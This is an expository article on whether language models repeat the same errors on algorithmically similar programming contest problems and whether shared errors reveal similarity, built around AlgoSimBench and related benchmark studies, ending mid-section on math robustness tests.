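# Whether language models repeat their mistakes on algorithmically similar problems, and whether shared mistakes can reveal similarity

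## What it means to make the same mistake on two different problems

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text from huge amounts of examples, and current models can turn a plain-English description of a task into working code. Researchers often test that skill on competitive programming puzzles, which are short, precisely stated problems that contestants solve by writing programs. Many puzzles that look unrelated can be solved with the same algorithm, or step-by-step method of calculation. A model that gets one of these puzzles wrong may get another wrong in the same way. If so, matching failures might help identify which puzzles share an algorithm.

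Both ideas come from *AlgoSimBench*, a paper about finding related problems. In its first version, Li and Mooney (2025) wrote that "LLMs tend to make similar types of mistakes on similar problems" and added that even wrong solutions can then point to related problems. They offered the quoted claim as one of three arguments for a search method and did not test it directly. A test would have to define "similar problem" and "same mistake", and the second is harder to define than it may seem.

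### Contest problems and the algorithms behind them

A contest problem usually presents its task through a short story. The statement also gives the input and output formats, time and memory limits, and a few sample inputs with their correct outputs. The contestant submits a program, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden tests. The program fails if it gives a wrong output on even one test. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this grading appeals to people who evaluate models largely because it leaves no room for opinion. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt.

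In one invented problem, a hiker has a bag that carries at most 10 kilograms and wants to pack the items with the highest total value, given each item's weight and value. In another, a radio station has a 60-second break and wants to choose the adverts that bring in the most income, given each advert's length and fee. The problems are the same except that seconds replace kilograms and fees replace values. Programmers call this task 0/1 knapsack because a solution either leaves an item out (0) or takes it whole (1). The standard algorithm is a form of dynamic programming. It adds one item at a time and works out the best total for every capacity from zero up to the limit, building each result from smaller ones that it has already stored.

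If the hiker's items are instead flour, oil and rice, and the hiker may take any fraction of each, the story is almost the same but a much simpler algorithm works. The program sorts the goods by value per kilogram, packs from the top of the list, and takes only as much of the last item as fits. This is a greedy method, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never revises an earlier choice. The two bag problems have only surface similarity. The whole-item bag problem is algorithmically similar to the advert break problem because the same specific technique solves both.

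In a later version of their paper, Li and Mooney show two such lookalikes from real contests, both about *n* friends standing along a line. In one, the task is to find the fewest and the most houses the friends can occupy after each moves at most one step, and a greedy method solves it. In the other, it is to find how soon they can all gather at one point, and the solution uses binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers.

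Researchers can choose how narrowly to define a technique. Contest websites use labels such as "dynamic programming", which cover hundreds of problems with little else in common, so Li and Mooney use narrower ones such as "0/1 knapsack". Even a narrow label may not match a model's correct solution, because a problem can have more than one correct algorithm. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) asked two models to explain their solutions to contest problems before writing code. On one problem, both explanations used techniques with different labels from the human-written reference solution, but this did not make either explanation wrong.

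### Wrong methods and faulty programs

Suppose the hiker cannot cut anything and has three items: one of 6 kilograms worth 13, and two of 5 kilograms worth 10 each. The greedy program takes the first item, which has the best value per kilogram. That leaves 4 kilograms of room, nothing else fits, and the program prints 13. The right answer is 20, from taking the two 5-kilogram items. This is a wrong-method error because the chosen algorithm cannot solve the problem as stated, even when it is implemented correctly.

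An implementation error is a fault in a program whose algorithm is suitable. For example, a common version of the knapsack program must go through the capacities from high to low, because going from low to high can pack the same item twice. On the three items above, the faulty program still prints the correct answer, 20, so only a test with different items would expose the error. The program packs one 5-kilogram item twice instead of packing both, and the two items are worth the same.

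The judge's verdict does not separate the two kinds of mistake. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) lists the usual verdicts: compile error for invalid syntax, runtime error for a crash, time limit exceeded, wrong answer for a program that finishes in time but prints incorrect output, and accepted. Greedy packing and the backwards loop both get "wrong answer", so someone has to read the attempt to tell them apart. Zheng and colleagues had olympiad medalists read failed submissions line by line and sort them into idea errors and implementation errors. Hadhoud and colleagues had an expert check the models' written explanations separately from the code.

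A correct program that runs too slowly is a borderline case. For example, a program that tries every possible selection from 40 items will eventually find the right answer, but it has about a trillion selections to try. This is also a wrong-method error, because the time limit is part of the problem statement. Hadhoud and colleagues likewise count a correct but too slow plan as incorrect.

### Four meanings of a shared mistake

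Two models make the same mistake on a multiple-choice question when they pick the same wrong option. This test doesn't work across two different problems, because both the right and wrong answers differ. For example, if the greedy program has to fill an advert break from one 40-second advert that pays 90 and two 30-second adverts that pay 60 each, it prints 90 instead of 120. The same error produced both 13 and 90, but no one could tell that from the numbers alone.

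To decide whether a model made the same mistake on two problems, a researcher has to describe both failures in common terms, and the answer depends on how coarse those terms are. Verdicts such as "wrong answer" are too coarse. In Jha and Jha's trial, 183 of the 199 programs that GPT-4o got wrong under one prompt received that verdict, so two of those failures drawn at random would share it about 85% of the time. They ran each program on at most three public tests, so the exact figure means little. The literal text of the code is too fine, because renaming a variable breaks the match. At least four definitions lie between these two.

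Under the definition closest to the algorithm, a model makes the same mistake when it uses the same unsuitable method on both problems, such as greedy packing in the bag and advert problems. In Li and Mooney's example of a failed attempt, a model likewise mistakes a dynamic programming problem for a greedy one. This definition is clear, but applying it takes an expert, and Hadhoud and colleagues report that such annotation can take several hours.

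Two attempts can also contain the same type of implementation slip, and whether the match gives any information about the problems depends on the slip. For example, if a total grows too large for the number type that stores it, the result is nonsense. That can happen both in the bag problem and in a problem about the shortest route through a road network, even though the two share no algorithm. The backwards loop is more specific to knapsack programs.

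A third definition counts mistakes as the same if the wrong programs resemble each other, which a computer can measure without anyone naming the error. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a measure called CodeBLEU on programs written for the same problem. It combines shared runs of symbols with the similarity of the programs' grammatical structure and of the paths that data take through them, with most of the weight on the last two. The greedy programs for the bag and the adverts would score very high, since both sort by a ratio, go through the list in order and add whatever fits. But the correct program for flour and oil is almost the same text as the wrong program for whole items, so similar code does not always contain a similar mistake. A model's general style also affects the score.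 In C++, programs from the same model scored 0.76 against each other on average, and programs from different models scored 0.55.

The last definition ignores the content of the error. Two problems share a mistake, in this thin sense, if the same set of models fails on both. The data for it form a correctness matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here is an invented one:

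| Model | Bag | Adverts | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models C, E and F fail both the bag problem and the adverts problem, but some overlap would occur by chance. According to Nogueira and colleagues, if two programs with unrelated failures fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of the same *T* tests, they will share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. Here the problems take the place of the programs, and the six models take the place of the tests. Three models fail each problem, so we would expect 3 × 3 / 6 = 1.5 shared failures by chance. The actual number is three for the bag and the adverts, and one for the bag and the route.

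Differences in overall skill also create overlap. Model F fails every problem, so it adds to the overlap of every pair of columns without showing which problems belong together. In a group that ranges from very weak to very strong models, any two hard problems will seem to go together because the weak models miss both. Co-failure therefore means more overlap than chance and overall skill would produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recorded results in the same form, using test inputs instead of questions, for 48 programs that each passed or failed on each of a million inputs.

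### Three claims that sound alike

With these definitions in hand, the loose idea that models share mistakes splits into three factual claims:

1. One model repeats an error across algorithmically similar problems.
2. Different models give the same wrong answer to one problem.
3. Certain problems are missed by the same models.

The first can hold without the second or the third. One model might always pack greedily while another always runs the loop backwards, so each repeats its own mistake but the two never make the same one. If every model instead failed each knapsack problem independently with probability one half, and packed greedily whenever it failed, the same error would recur in every failure, but the sets of models that fail on any two problems would overlap no more than expected by chance.

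The second claim is about a single problem, so it doesn't imply either of the other two. For example, an ambiguous sentence in the advert problem could lead every model to misread it in the same way, but this wouldn't affect the bag problem, which lacks that sentence.

As for the third, model C may have packed the bag greedily and run out of time on the adverts. If so, it failed twice without repeating an error. Different models can also fail the same question with different wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models in a test got wrong, and all 37 chose the same wrong option on only one of them.

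Programs can fail together without sharing the same error, and researchers studied this before language models existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program. On a million random inputs, as Ron and colleagues recount, the programs failed together significantly more often than independent errors would produce. Susan Brilliant, with Knight and Leveson, later traced the faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but other errors that appeared different also made programs fail on related inputs. In the bag problem, for example, a program that ranks items by value alone, ignoring weight, also prints 13. Because test results do not determine which fault caused them, Nogueira and colleagues inspected failing programs by hand.

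### Why a shared wrong answer tells more than a shared right one

Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must both be right on at least 80% of them, so they will agree on those questions even if they are otherwise dissimilar. Studies of whether shared mistakes reveal similarity therefore look only at questions that both models get wrong.

A question with *k* options, one of them correct, has *k* − 1 wrong options. Two models that each pick a wrong option at random will match with probability 1/(*k* − 1), which is a third for four options and a ninth for ten. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability as its baseline. Its average over a set of questions with three to ten options is 0.127.

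The baseline of 1/(*k* − 1) is usually too low, because some wrong options attract more errors than others. Suppose one of three wrong options draws 70% of all errors and the other two draw 15% each. Two models that both answer incorrectly, choosing independently at these rates, would match 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), well above a third. A match rate above 1/(*k* − 1) rules out random guessing, but the cause may be the question rather than anything the models share.

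When one model answers two different problems, the natural baseline is the same model's errors on unrelated problems. The 1/(*k* − 1) baseline doesn't apply because the two problems have no common list of options.

### From a shared error to a similar problem

That comparison matters even more for Li and Mooney's inference, which goes from similar errors to similar problems. The first claim goes only from similar problems to similar errors, so using errors to find related problems relies on a fourth claim, which needs its own evidence.

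A model that packed greedily whenever a problem asked for a maximum would fully satisfy the first claim, since it would make the same error on the bag and on the adverts. But it would also make that error on hundreds of maximisation problems that need quite different algorithms, so matching errors would be almost useless for finding the knapsack problems among them. Conversely, a model might run the loop backwards in only one knapsack program out of twenty and so seldom repeat the error, but if the error hardly ever occurs elsewhere, two programs that both contain it very probably address related problems. How well matching errors reveal similarity depends on how much more often they occur on similar pairs than on dissimilar pairs of the same difficulty, which a study of similar pairs alone cannot measure.

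## Experiments that compare a model's attempted solutions

The most direct evidence that similar attempts can reveal similar problems comes from Li and Mooney's experiment with AlgoSimBench, a set of multiple-choice questions they wrote. Each question asks a model to pick which of four problems is algorithmically similar to a given one. Models chose correctly more often when they compared attempted solutions than when they compared the problem statements. This held even for some models whose programs usually failed. But a failed program may use an unsuitable algorithm or a suitable one with a bug, and the published results do not distinguish between these cases.

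### Building the questions

Li and Mooney took their labels from four websites that teach contest algorithms and list practice problems under each technique. They collected 1,522 problems, most of them from the contest site Codeforces, each with a correct human-written solution. They then merged labels that meant the same thing and dropped broad or ambiguous ones. This left 1,317 problems with an average of 1.11 labels each, so most have only one.

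From these they made 402 questions, which use 903 of the problems and 231 labels. Each question has a given problem and four options. The correct option has exactly the same labels as the given problem, while the three distractors share no label with it and come from different subcategories of algorithm. To make the wording misleading, Li and Mooney chose the correct option from among the candidates by taking the one whose statement least resembled the given problem, and they chose distractors whose statements most resembled it. They measured resemblance with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists.

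One of these questions gives the earlier problem about friends and houses, and includes its lookalike about gathering at one point as a distractor. The correct option, about cats playing a game with coloured ribbons, shares the labels "greedy stays ahead" and "structural arguments" with the given problem. These labels are much broader than "0/1 knapsack". "Greedy stays ahead" is a common way to prove that a greedy method works, and it fits many problems that have little else in common. So in some questions, the "similar" pair shares a style of reasoning more than a specific algorithm.

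The format is well suited to testing whether models repeat their mistakes on similar problems, because each question compares one similar pair of problems with three dissimilar pairs. If a model used a greedy approach on every problem, its attempts at the distractors would look greedy too, so comparing attempts would not help it find the similar problem. Shared stories cannot produce a high score either, since matching problems by story leads to the wrong options. The design does not control for difficulty, so a distractor may be much easier or harder than the correct option.

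### How attempted solution matching works

Attempted solution matching (ASM) replaces each problem statement with a model's first attempt to solve it. For one question, it goes as follows:

1. The model receives one of the five problems and an instruction to solve it. It may reason as long as it likes before it answers in a fixed format.
2. In the English version, the answer describes how to solve the problem in words and equations. In the program version, the answer is a Python program.
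3. The model does the same for the other four problems, one at a time. Nobody corrects the attempts or discards the wrong ones.
4. The model then sees the five attempts without the statements, and picks the option closest to the given problem in topic and "algorithmic tricks and ideas".

Suppose the given problem is the hiker's bag and the correct option is the advert break. If a model wrongly sorts by value per kilogram in the first and by fee per second in the second, its two wrong attempts look alike and ASM can match them. If it correctly solves the bag problem with dynamic programming but wrongly fills the advert break greedily, the match is harder to detect.

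The instruction for the English version includes a sample answer that calls a problem a "classic subset sum problem" and proposes "0-1 knapsack". This encourages the model to name a technique, so the last step can amount to checking whether two explanations name the same one. An explanation can also name the right technique and then make a mistake, so two faulty explanations can match even if their mistakes differ.

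Li and Mooney compared ASM with three alternatives. In the first, the model compared the original problem statements. In the second, it rewrote each problem as a formal summary without the story and compared the summaries, without solving the problems. In the third, it compared human-written reference solutions, which would not be available in practice.

### Results when a model makes the choice

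A model that guessed would get 25% of the questions right. The twelve models scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | Statements | English attempts | Program attempts | Reference solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.8 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3 | 53.0 | 53.9 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.9 | 26.4 | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 54.4 |
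| GPT-4o | 41.5 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 63.4 |
| o3-mini | 65.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7 | 69.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.2 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.2 | 54.7 | 53.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.2 | 57.9 | 55.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50.7 | 68.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 |
| Average | 45.1 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 59.7 |

The averages are the ones Li and Mooney print, but the twelve scores for statements actually average 45.7%, so the gain from ASM is slightly smaller than they report. Attempts still close more than half of the gap between statements and reference solutions. Summaries average 44.2%, no better than statements, so removing the story does not help these models unless they also try to solve the problem.

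With 402 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. When Li and Mooney shuffled the order of the options, GPT-4o's score on English attempts ranged from 50.2% to 54.7%. Most of the gains from ASM are much larger than this variation, but most of the differences between English attempts and programs are not. Still, nine of the twelve models scored higher with English attempts than with programs.

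An ASM score depends on the model's skill at both writing attempts and comparing them. Llama 3.1 8B stays close to chance even when given correct solutions, so we can infer little about its attempts from its low ASM scores. Qwen3-0.6B has nearly the same problem.

Li and Mooney also found no significant correlation between a problem's Codeforces difficulty rating and the chance that a model failed to pick the similar option (correlation −0.15, p = 0.45). They conclude that solving a problem and recognising what kind of problem it is are fairly separate abilities. For instance, a model may recognise that a task needs a particular data structure without being able to program it.

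That p-value cannot come from 402 separate questions, because a correlation of −0.15 would then have a p-value of about 0.003. It fits about 27 data points. Codeforces ratings run from 800 to 3500 in steps of 100, which makes 28 levels, so Li and Mooney may have averaged the results at each level. Either way, harder problems were not harder to match. The same figure for ASM alone would be useful, because models fail more often on hard problems. If failed attempts were useless, ASM's accuracy should fall as difficulty rises.

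The type of algorithm seemed to matter more. Models easily recognised problems about shortest paths, but they often missed those that called for dynamic programming or the fast Fourier transform, a method for multiplying long polynomials quickly, because these techniques turn up in such varied settings.

### Matching attempts by their words

A model that compares the attempts might work out what the original problem was, notice the error in an attempt, and choose on that basis. A second experiment rules this out by comparing the attempts with a simple formula instead of a model.

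BM25 is a standard formula for ranking search results. It scores a document by the words it shares with a query, and here the query is the attempt at the given problem and the documents are the attempts at the four options. The score of a document is the sum, over the words in the query, of

IDF × *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*L*ₐ)).

IDF is a weight that is larger for words found in fewer documents, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length, and *L*ₐ is the average length. Li and Mooney set *k*₁ to 1.2 and *b* to 0.75. With these values, in a document of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its IDF, and a word that occurs ten times contributes only 1.96 times its IDF. So a rare word such as "knapsack" can outweigh many repetitions of a common one, and long documents gain little advantage from their length.

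BM25 picked the correct option only 12.7% of the time on problem statements, about half the rate of guessing, as expected given their misleading wording. It reached 29.6% on summaries, 40.4% on programs, and 43.7% on English attempts, averaged over the seven models that wrote them. Results on English attempts ranged from 35.3% for those by GPT-4o-mini to 52.2% for those by DeepSeek-R1. Embedding models averaged only 30% to 34% on the same attempts. Li and Mooney suggest that algorithm names are better clues than a solution's full content, and BM25 is good at picking up names.

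The similarity is therefore in the text of the attempts, and some of it can be found without further reasoning. However, these figures combine right and wrong attempts.

### How much the failed attempts contribute

Li and Mooney report pass@1 for six models on the programs used for ASM. Qwen3-4B solves only 16.0% of the problems, but its accuracy rises from 43.3% when it compares problem statements to 53.9% when it compares its own programs. This suggests that failed attempts are useful, because a model that solves so few problems would otherwise gain little from comparing its programs. Li and Mooney call it surprising that incorrect programs help so much.

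The reported figures also allow a stricter check. Suppose that all of ASM's success came from questions where the model had solved the given problem, the correct option or both. If it solves a share *p* of the problems in each of these two roles, such questions make up at most 2*p* of the total. Now assume that ASM gets every one of them right. If its overall accuracy is *A*, its accuracy on the remaining questions, where both attempts failed, must be at least

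(*A* − 2*p*) / (1 − 2*p*).

For Qwen3-4B, at most 32% of the questions have a solved given problem or a solved correct option. Even if all of those were right, the accuracy on the others is at least (53.9 − 32)/68, or 32%. Applied to all six models, the formula gives:

| Model | pass@1 (%) | ASM accuracy with programs (%) | Minimum accuracy when both attempts failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.8 | 31.3 | 29% |
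| Qwen3-4B | 16.0 | 53.9 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9 | 57.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 | 42.5 | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 | 53.0 | no useful bound |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.1 | 70.4 | no useful bound |

The minimum for GPT-4o-mini is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it is inconclusive. For the two strongest models, all of the correct choices could have come from questions with at least one solved problem. Only the three small Qwen models have a minimum above chance.

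The calculation assumes that a model's pass@1 is the same for given problems and correct options as for the whole set. That is reasonable, since 903 problems fill 2,010 places in the questions and many must appear in more than one role. But if Qwen3-4B solved 19.3% of the problems in those two roles instead of 16.0%, its minimum would drop to 25%, which is chance. Sampling also adds uncertainty, because a standard error of 2.5 points in the overall accuracy becomes 3.7 points in the minimum. So 32% is only about two standard errors above chance, and the 29% for Qwen3-0.6B could easily be luck.

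However, the bound is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes ASM is right on every question where the model solved either problem, but Qwen3-4B gets only 59.2% right when all five solutions are correct. If it also scored 59.2% on the questions with a solved problem, its accuracy on the rest would be about 51%. The same estimate for GPT-4o-mini is 35%. These estimates are not guaranteed, but they make it likely that failed programs carry a good deal of information about which problems are similar.

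Failed programs may not carry more information than the problem statements do. Qwen3-4B gets 43.3% right from statements overall, but Li and Mooney do not give its score from statements on the questions where both programs failed. A correctly solved distractor might also help a model rule that option out. These results also don't show that the mistake is the useful part of a failed program.

### Suitable algorithms in faulty programs

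Suppose a model correctly treats both the bag and the advert break as knapsack problems, but runs the loop in the wrong direction in one program and misreads the input in the other. Both programs would fail, but they would still match easily because both fill in a table of best totals by capacity. ASM would then work because the model used the right algorithm both times, even though it repeated no mistake.

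In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud and colleagues tested 19 models on 83 contest problems. Each model wrote programs from the problem statement alone, with its own explanation of the solution, and with an explanation by the people who set or tested the problem. Average pass@1 was 23.2% from the statement alone and 23.1% with the model's own explanation. It rose only to 37.7% with the expert explanation, so models failed more than 60% of the time even when told the right algorithm. Qwen3-8B, which is also in AlgoSimBench, went from 15.7% to 24.1%.

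These results show that implementation errors are common, but not how often a model finds the right algorithm by itself. For that, an expert read 22 explanations of 11 problems, half by DeepSeek-R1 and half by GPT-5. The expert judged 15 of the explanations correct, and 12 of those led to programs that passed. None of the seven incorrect explanations did. The ten failures therefore break down as follows:

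| State of the idea | Failed programs |
|---|---|
| Correct algorithm | 3 |
| Sound algorithm, but too slow | 2 |
| Wrong algorithm | 5 |

Half of the failures were based on a sound idea, if the slow solutions are counted. The expert judged that two of the five wrong algorithms needed only minor edits, one needed major edits, and two were completely wrong. In one that needed minor edits, GPT-5 correctly treated the problem as a walk through a network but passed information in only one direction when the solution needed both. The expert also tagged each explanation with the broad techniques it used, and four of the five shared at least one tag with the expert solution. The fifth, in which DeepSeek-R1 used dynamic programming on a network flow problem, shared none.

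ASM could match some of the failed attempts by their correct parts. But there are only ten failures, and they come from models much stronger than the small Qwen models. Hadhoud and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro grade the explanations of all 19 models. It agreed with the expert on the correctness of 18 of the 22 explanations. In its grading, a wrong algorithm was the main reason for incorrect explanations from most models, especially open-weight ones. Qwen3-4B may therefore choose unsuitable methods quite often, in which case some of ASM's success with it would have to come from wrong methods that match.

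The choice of programming language has the opposite effect. Hadhoud and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested in both languages did better in C++ than in Python, partly because Python programs often run out of time even when the algorithm is right. Models write Python in the program version of ASM, so some of the programs that fail may use a correct algorithm but run too slowly.

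In one problem from the expert's reading, whether the models shared a mistake depends on how a shared mistake is defined. The task was to seat students from two faculties in pairs, and both models proposed a greedy method that fails. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that students could move freely, when they could only shift into an adjacent empty seat. GPT-5 paired neighbours without considering that some pairings use up more seats than others. The two attempts use the same broad technique but make different errors. The problem setters noted that many human teams had also rushed into a wrong greedy solution.

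### Story words, input code and uniform style

Attempts might also match for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. For example, an explanation of the hiker's problem will probably mention the bag and the kilograms. In an ordinary collection of problems, such story details could make attempts look similar. In AlgoSimBench, they can only make the algorithmically similar problem harder to identify, because the distractors' stories are more like the original problem's story.

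A related explanation is that ASM works by removing misleading words. The summaries test this because they remove the story without solving the problem. With BM25, accuracy rises from 12.7% to 29.6% when summaries replace the problem statements, and to 43.7% when English attempts replace them. Removing the story thus accounts for about half of the improvement, and the attempted solutions add another 14 points.

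It is harder to rule out that ASM is matching programs by their input code. Nearly every program for a problem about a tree (a network without loops) begins by reading a list of connections and storing each point's neighbours. Two programs can share this code even if the rest of each is wrong in unrelated ways. Since the correct option has the same labels as the given problem, it will often have the same kind of input too. Deleting the input code from every program and running ASM again would be a simple control, but Li and Mooney don't report doing this.

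In the 2025 version of their paper, Li and Mooney also argued that one model writes all five attempts in a uniform style, whereas human reference solutions come from many people with different habits. Uniform style cannot by itself favour the correct option, because the distractors are in the same style, but it can make a real similarity easier to see by removing differences unrelated to the algorithm. This would explain why BM25 scored higher on GPT-4o-mini's programs (34.8%) than on the correct human programs (32.6%), even though about four in five of the model's programs were wrong.

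Models also vary less than humans in the algorithms they choose. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems and estimated how varied the algorithms were. Their score runs from 1, if all the solutions are alike, to the number of solutions. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, and the most varied model scored 4.84. The models also tended to use whichever approach was more popular with humans. A model that relies on a few methods is more likely to use the same one on two similar problems, whether or not it is correct. But it may also use that method on dissimilar problems, and we can't tell from these results which effect is larger, because Jangra and Muresan compared solutions to the same problem.

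### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scattered failures

Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 70.5% of the time with reference solutions but only 53.0% with its own programs, the largest gap of the twelve models. Its English attempts did little better, at 54.7%, so the problem is not limited to code. The gap suggests that Claude does not always fail in the same way on similar problems. If it did, its own attempts should be about as easy to match as correct solutions, since two wrong greedy programs, for example, would resemble each other as much as two right ones. Li and Mooney take the gap to mean that Claude does not find the right algorithm when its attempts fail.

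If that is so, its wrong algorithms cannot match each other very well either. If Claude scores 70.5% on questions where it solved both the given problem and the correct option, its accuracy on all the other questions would be roughly 41% to 50%, depending on how often its successes fall on the same question. It scores 44.2% overall from statements, so failed attempts seem to add little or nothing.

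Questions where a model solves only one of the two problems could hide consistent failure, because a right attempt and a wrong one may not match even if two wrong ones would. Claude solves 41.0% of the problems, so about 48% of its questions would be of this kind if its successes are independent. But so are about 50% of DeepSeek-R1's questions, and it does as well with its own programs (70.4%) as with reference solutions (70.6%). DeepSeek-R1's failed programs probably contain the right algorithm more often than Claude's do. If so, neither model seems to repeat its mistakes, because DeepSeek-R1 would mostly be repeating good ideas and Claude would be making different errors on similar problems.

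GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also lose 10 to 14 points when their own programs replace reference solutions. The other eight models lose less than 6 points or gain slightly. Language models therefore do not all fail consistently, and it is possible that none of these do.

### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Li and Mooney covered seven models and did not report how many attempts were correct. In the version accepted for the IJCAI 2026 conference, they added four Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and the pass@1 results, and removed the claim that models make similar mistakes on similar problems.

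In the new version, Li and Mooney write instead that "algorithmically similar problems tend to produce similar solution attempts". This claim is safer because it covers good ideas as well as bad ones and does not imply that errors repeat. The experiments support it for most of the models.

Part of Li and Mooney's reasoning still relies on the older idea. An earlier search method compared a model's attempt at a new problem with correct human solutions to old ones. Li and Mooney object that this fails when the model chooses the wrong approach, and they propose comparing the model's attempts at both problems instead. That only helps if the model tends to choose the same wrong approach on similar problems. If its wrong choices were unrelated, comparing two wrong attempts would work no better than comparing a wrong attempt with a correct solution, apart from any benefit of uniform style.

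The models in both versions are now old. The tested releases of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from July to October 2024, and o3-mini from January 2025. GPT-4o solved 7.2% of the problems used by Hadhoud and colleagues, while GPT-5 solved 67.5%. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model, had a pass rate of 76.8% in tests by Jangra and Muresan. A current model would solve many of the AlgoSimBench problems, so researchers would need harder ones to collect enough failures. It is unknown whether those failures would be more or less consistent than the old ones.

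### The missing test

No published result gives ASM's accuracy on questions where the attempts at the given problem and the correct option both use a wrong method. That accuracy would show whether wrong methods can reveal similarity. Computing it would require new attempts, because the question file that Li and Mooney released contains problem identifiers and labels but not the models' solutions.

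Someone would also have to identify the method in each attempt. Jangra and Muresan had a model do this for human programs, using a list of 13 broad approaches, 64 techniques and 22 data structures. Labels alone would not show which methods are wrong. A correct method can have a different label from the reference solution, and the expert who read explanations for Hadhoud and colleagues found some that were wrong even though they had the same tags as the expert solution. An expert, or a model checked against one, would have to judge whether each method could solve the problem within its limits. This could be easier with problems altered so that the old algorithm no longer works, as in *AlgoBench* (2026), because one wrong method would be known in advance.

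Researchers should then compare the model's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on the same questions when it works from the problem statements, and with its accuracy on questions where both programs had a suitable algorithm but a bug. If ASM dropped to about 25% when both methods were wrong, its success with failed programs would come from programs that had a suitable algorithm but a bug. If it stayed well above 25%, researchers should next count how often the model used the same wrong method on both problems, and how often it used that method on equally difficult distractors.

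AlgoSimBench may be too small for this experiment with a single model. Qwen3-4B fails on 84% of the problems. If half of those failures involved a wrong method and were spread independently across the problems, both methods would be wrong in about 71 of the 402 questions. The standard error at chance level would then be about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 25% from 45% but not from 32%.

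## Tests that change the wording or the algorithm required

AlgoSimBench pairs problems that different people wrote, so the two problems in a pair differ in many ways. Other researchers change one thing about a single problem. They either reword it and keep the algorithm, or make a small edit that makes the old algorithm fail. These experiments show that language models apply familiar methods to problems where those methods don't work. There is much less evidence that a model repeats a mistake when only the wording changes, partly because few researchers compared the mistakes.

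### Two opposite experiments

Suppose a model packs the hiker's bag greedily and gets the wrong answer. The advert break has a new story but needs the same algorithm. The bag of flour, oil and rice has nearly the same story but needs a different one. What the model does next depends on what its errors follow:

| Change to the problem | If errors follow the algorithm | If errors follow the look |
|---|---|---|
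| New wording, same algorithm | The same error comes back | The error changes or disappears |
| Similar wording, new algorithm | The error changes or disappears | The same method comes back |

When researchers change which algorithm a problem requires, they usually start from a problem that the model can solve. If the model then reuses its original method, that method is wrong only because the problem has changed.

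A drop in average accuracy can't show whether a model repeats its mistakes or whether shared mistakes reveal similarity. If a model falls from 80 correct answers in 100 to 70 after a rewording, it may have failed the same 20 problems plus ten new ones, or failed 20 new ones and solved ten that it had missed before. It may also fail the same problem twice by making different errors, so identifying repeated mistakes requires comparing the errors on each problem.

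### Rewording and renaming

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model reword factual and mathematical questions, then removed any rewording that changed the meaning. They gave the remaining questions to 13 models, which always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling could not explain a change of answer. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, but answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% with its answers to the original wording and 82.1% with its most common answers across all wordings, but the two answers differed on 12.7% of the problems.

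Results on multiple-choice questions are similar. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer to every rewording of about 70% to 85% of questions, and two to four different answers across the rewordings of each remaining question.

Some errors therefore depend on the exact wording. But both sets of figures mix right and wrong answers, so they don't show how often wrong answers recurred. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a test that changes only the name of a person or thing in factual questions. One model wrongly answered that José García Castro plays baseball, but correctly answered soccer when the question called him Pepillo II. Recalling a fact requires no algorithm, though, so this only shows that a new name can be enough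 to remove an error.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, made larger changes to much harder problems. Their test, PutnamGAP, contains 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, and five altered versions of each. Four versions only rename the symbols, using names that are helpful, unrelated, misleading or meaningless. For example, a radius *r* might become "radius", "monument", "perimeterlength" or "qzxwvtnp".

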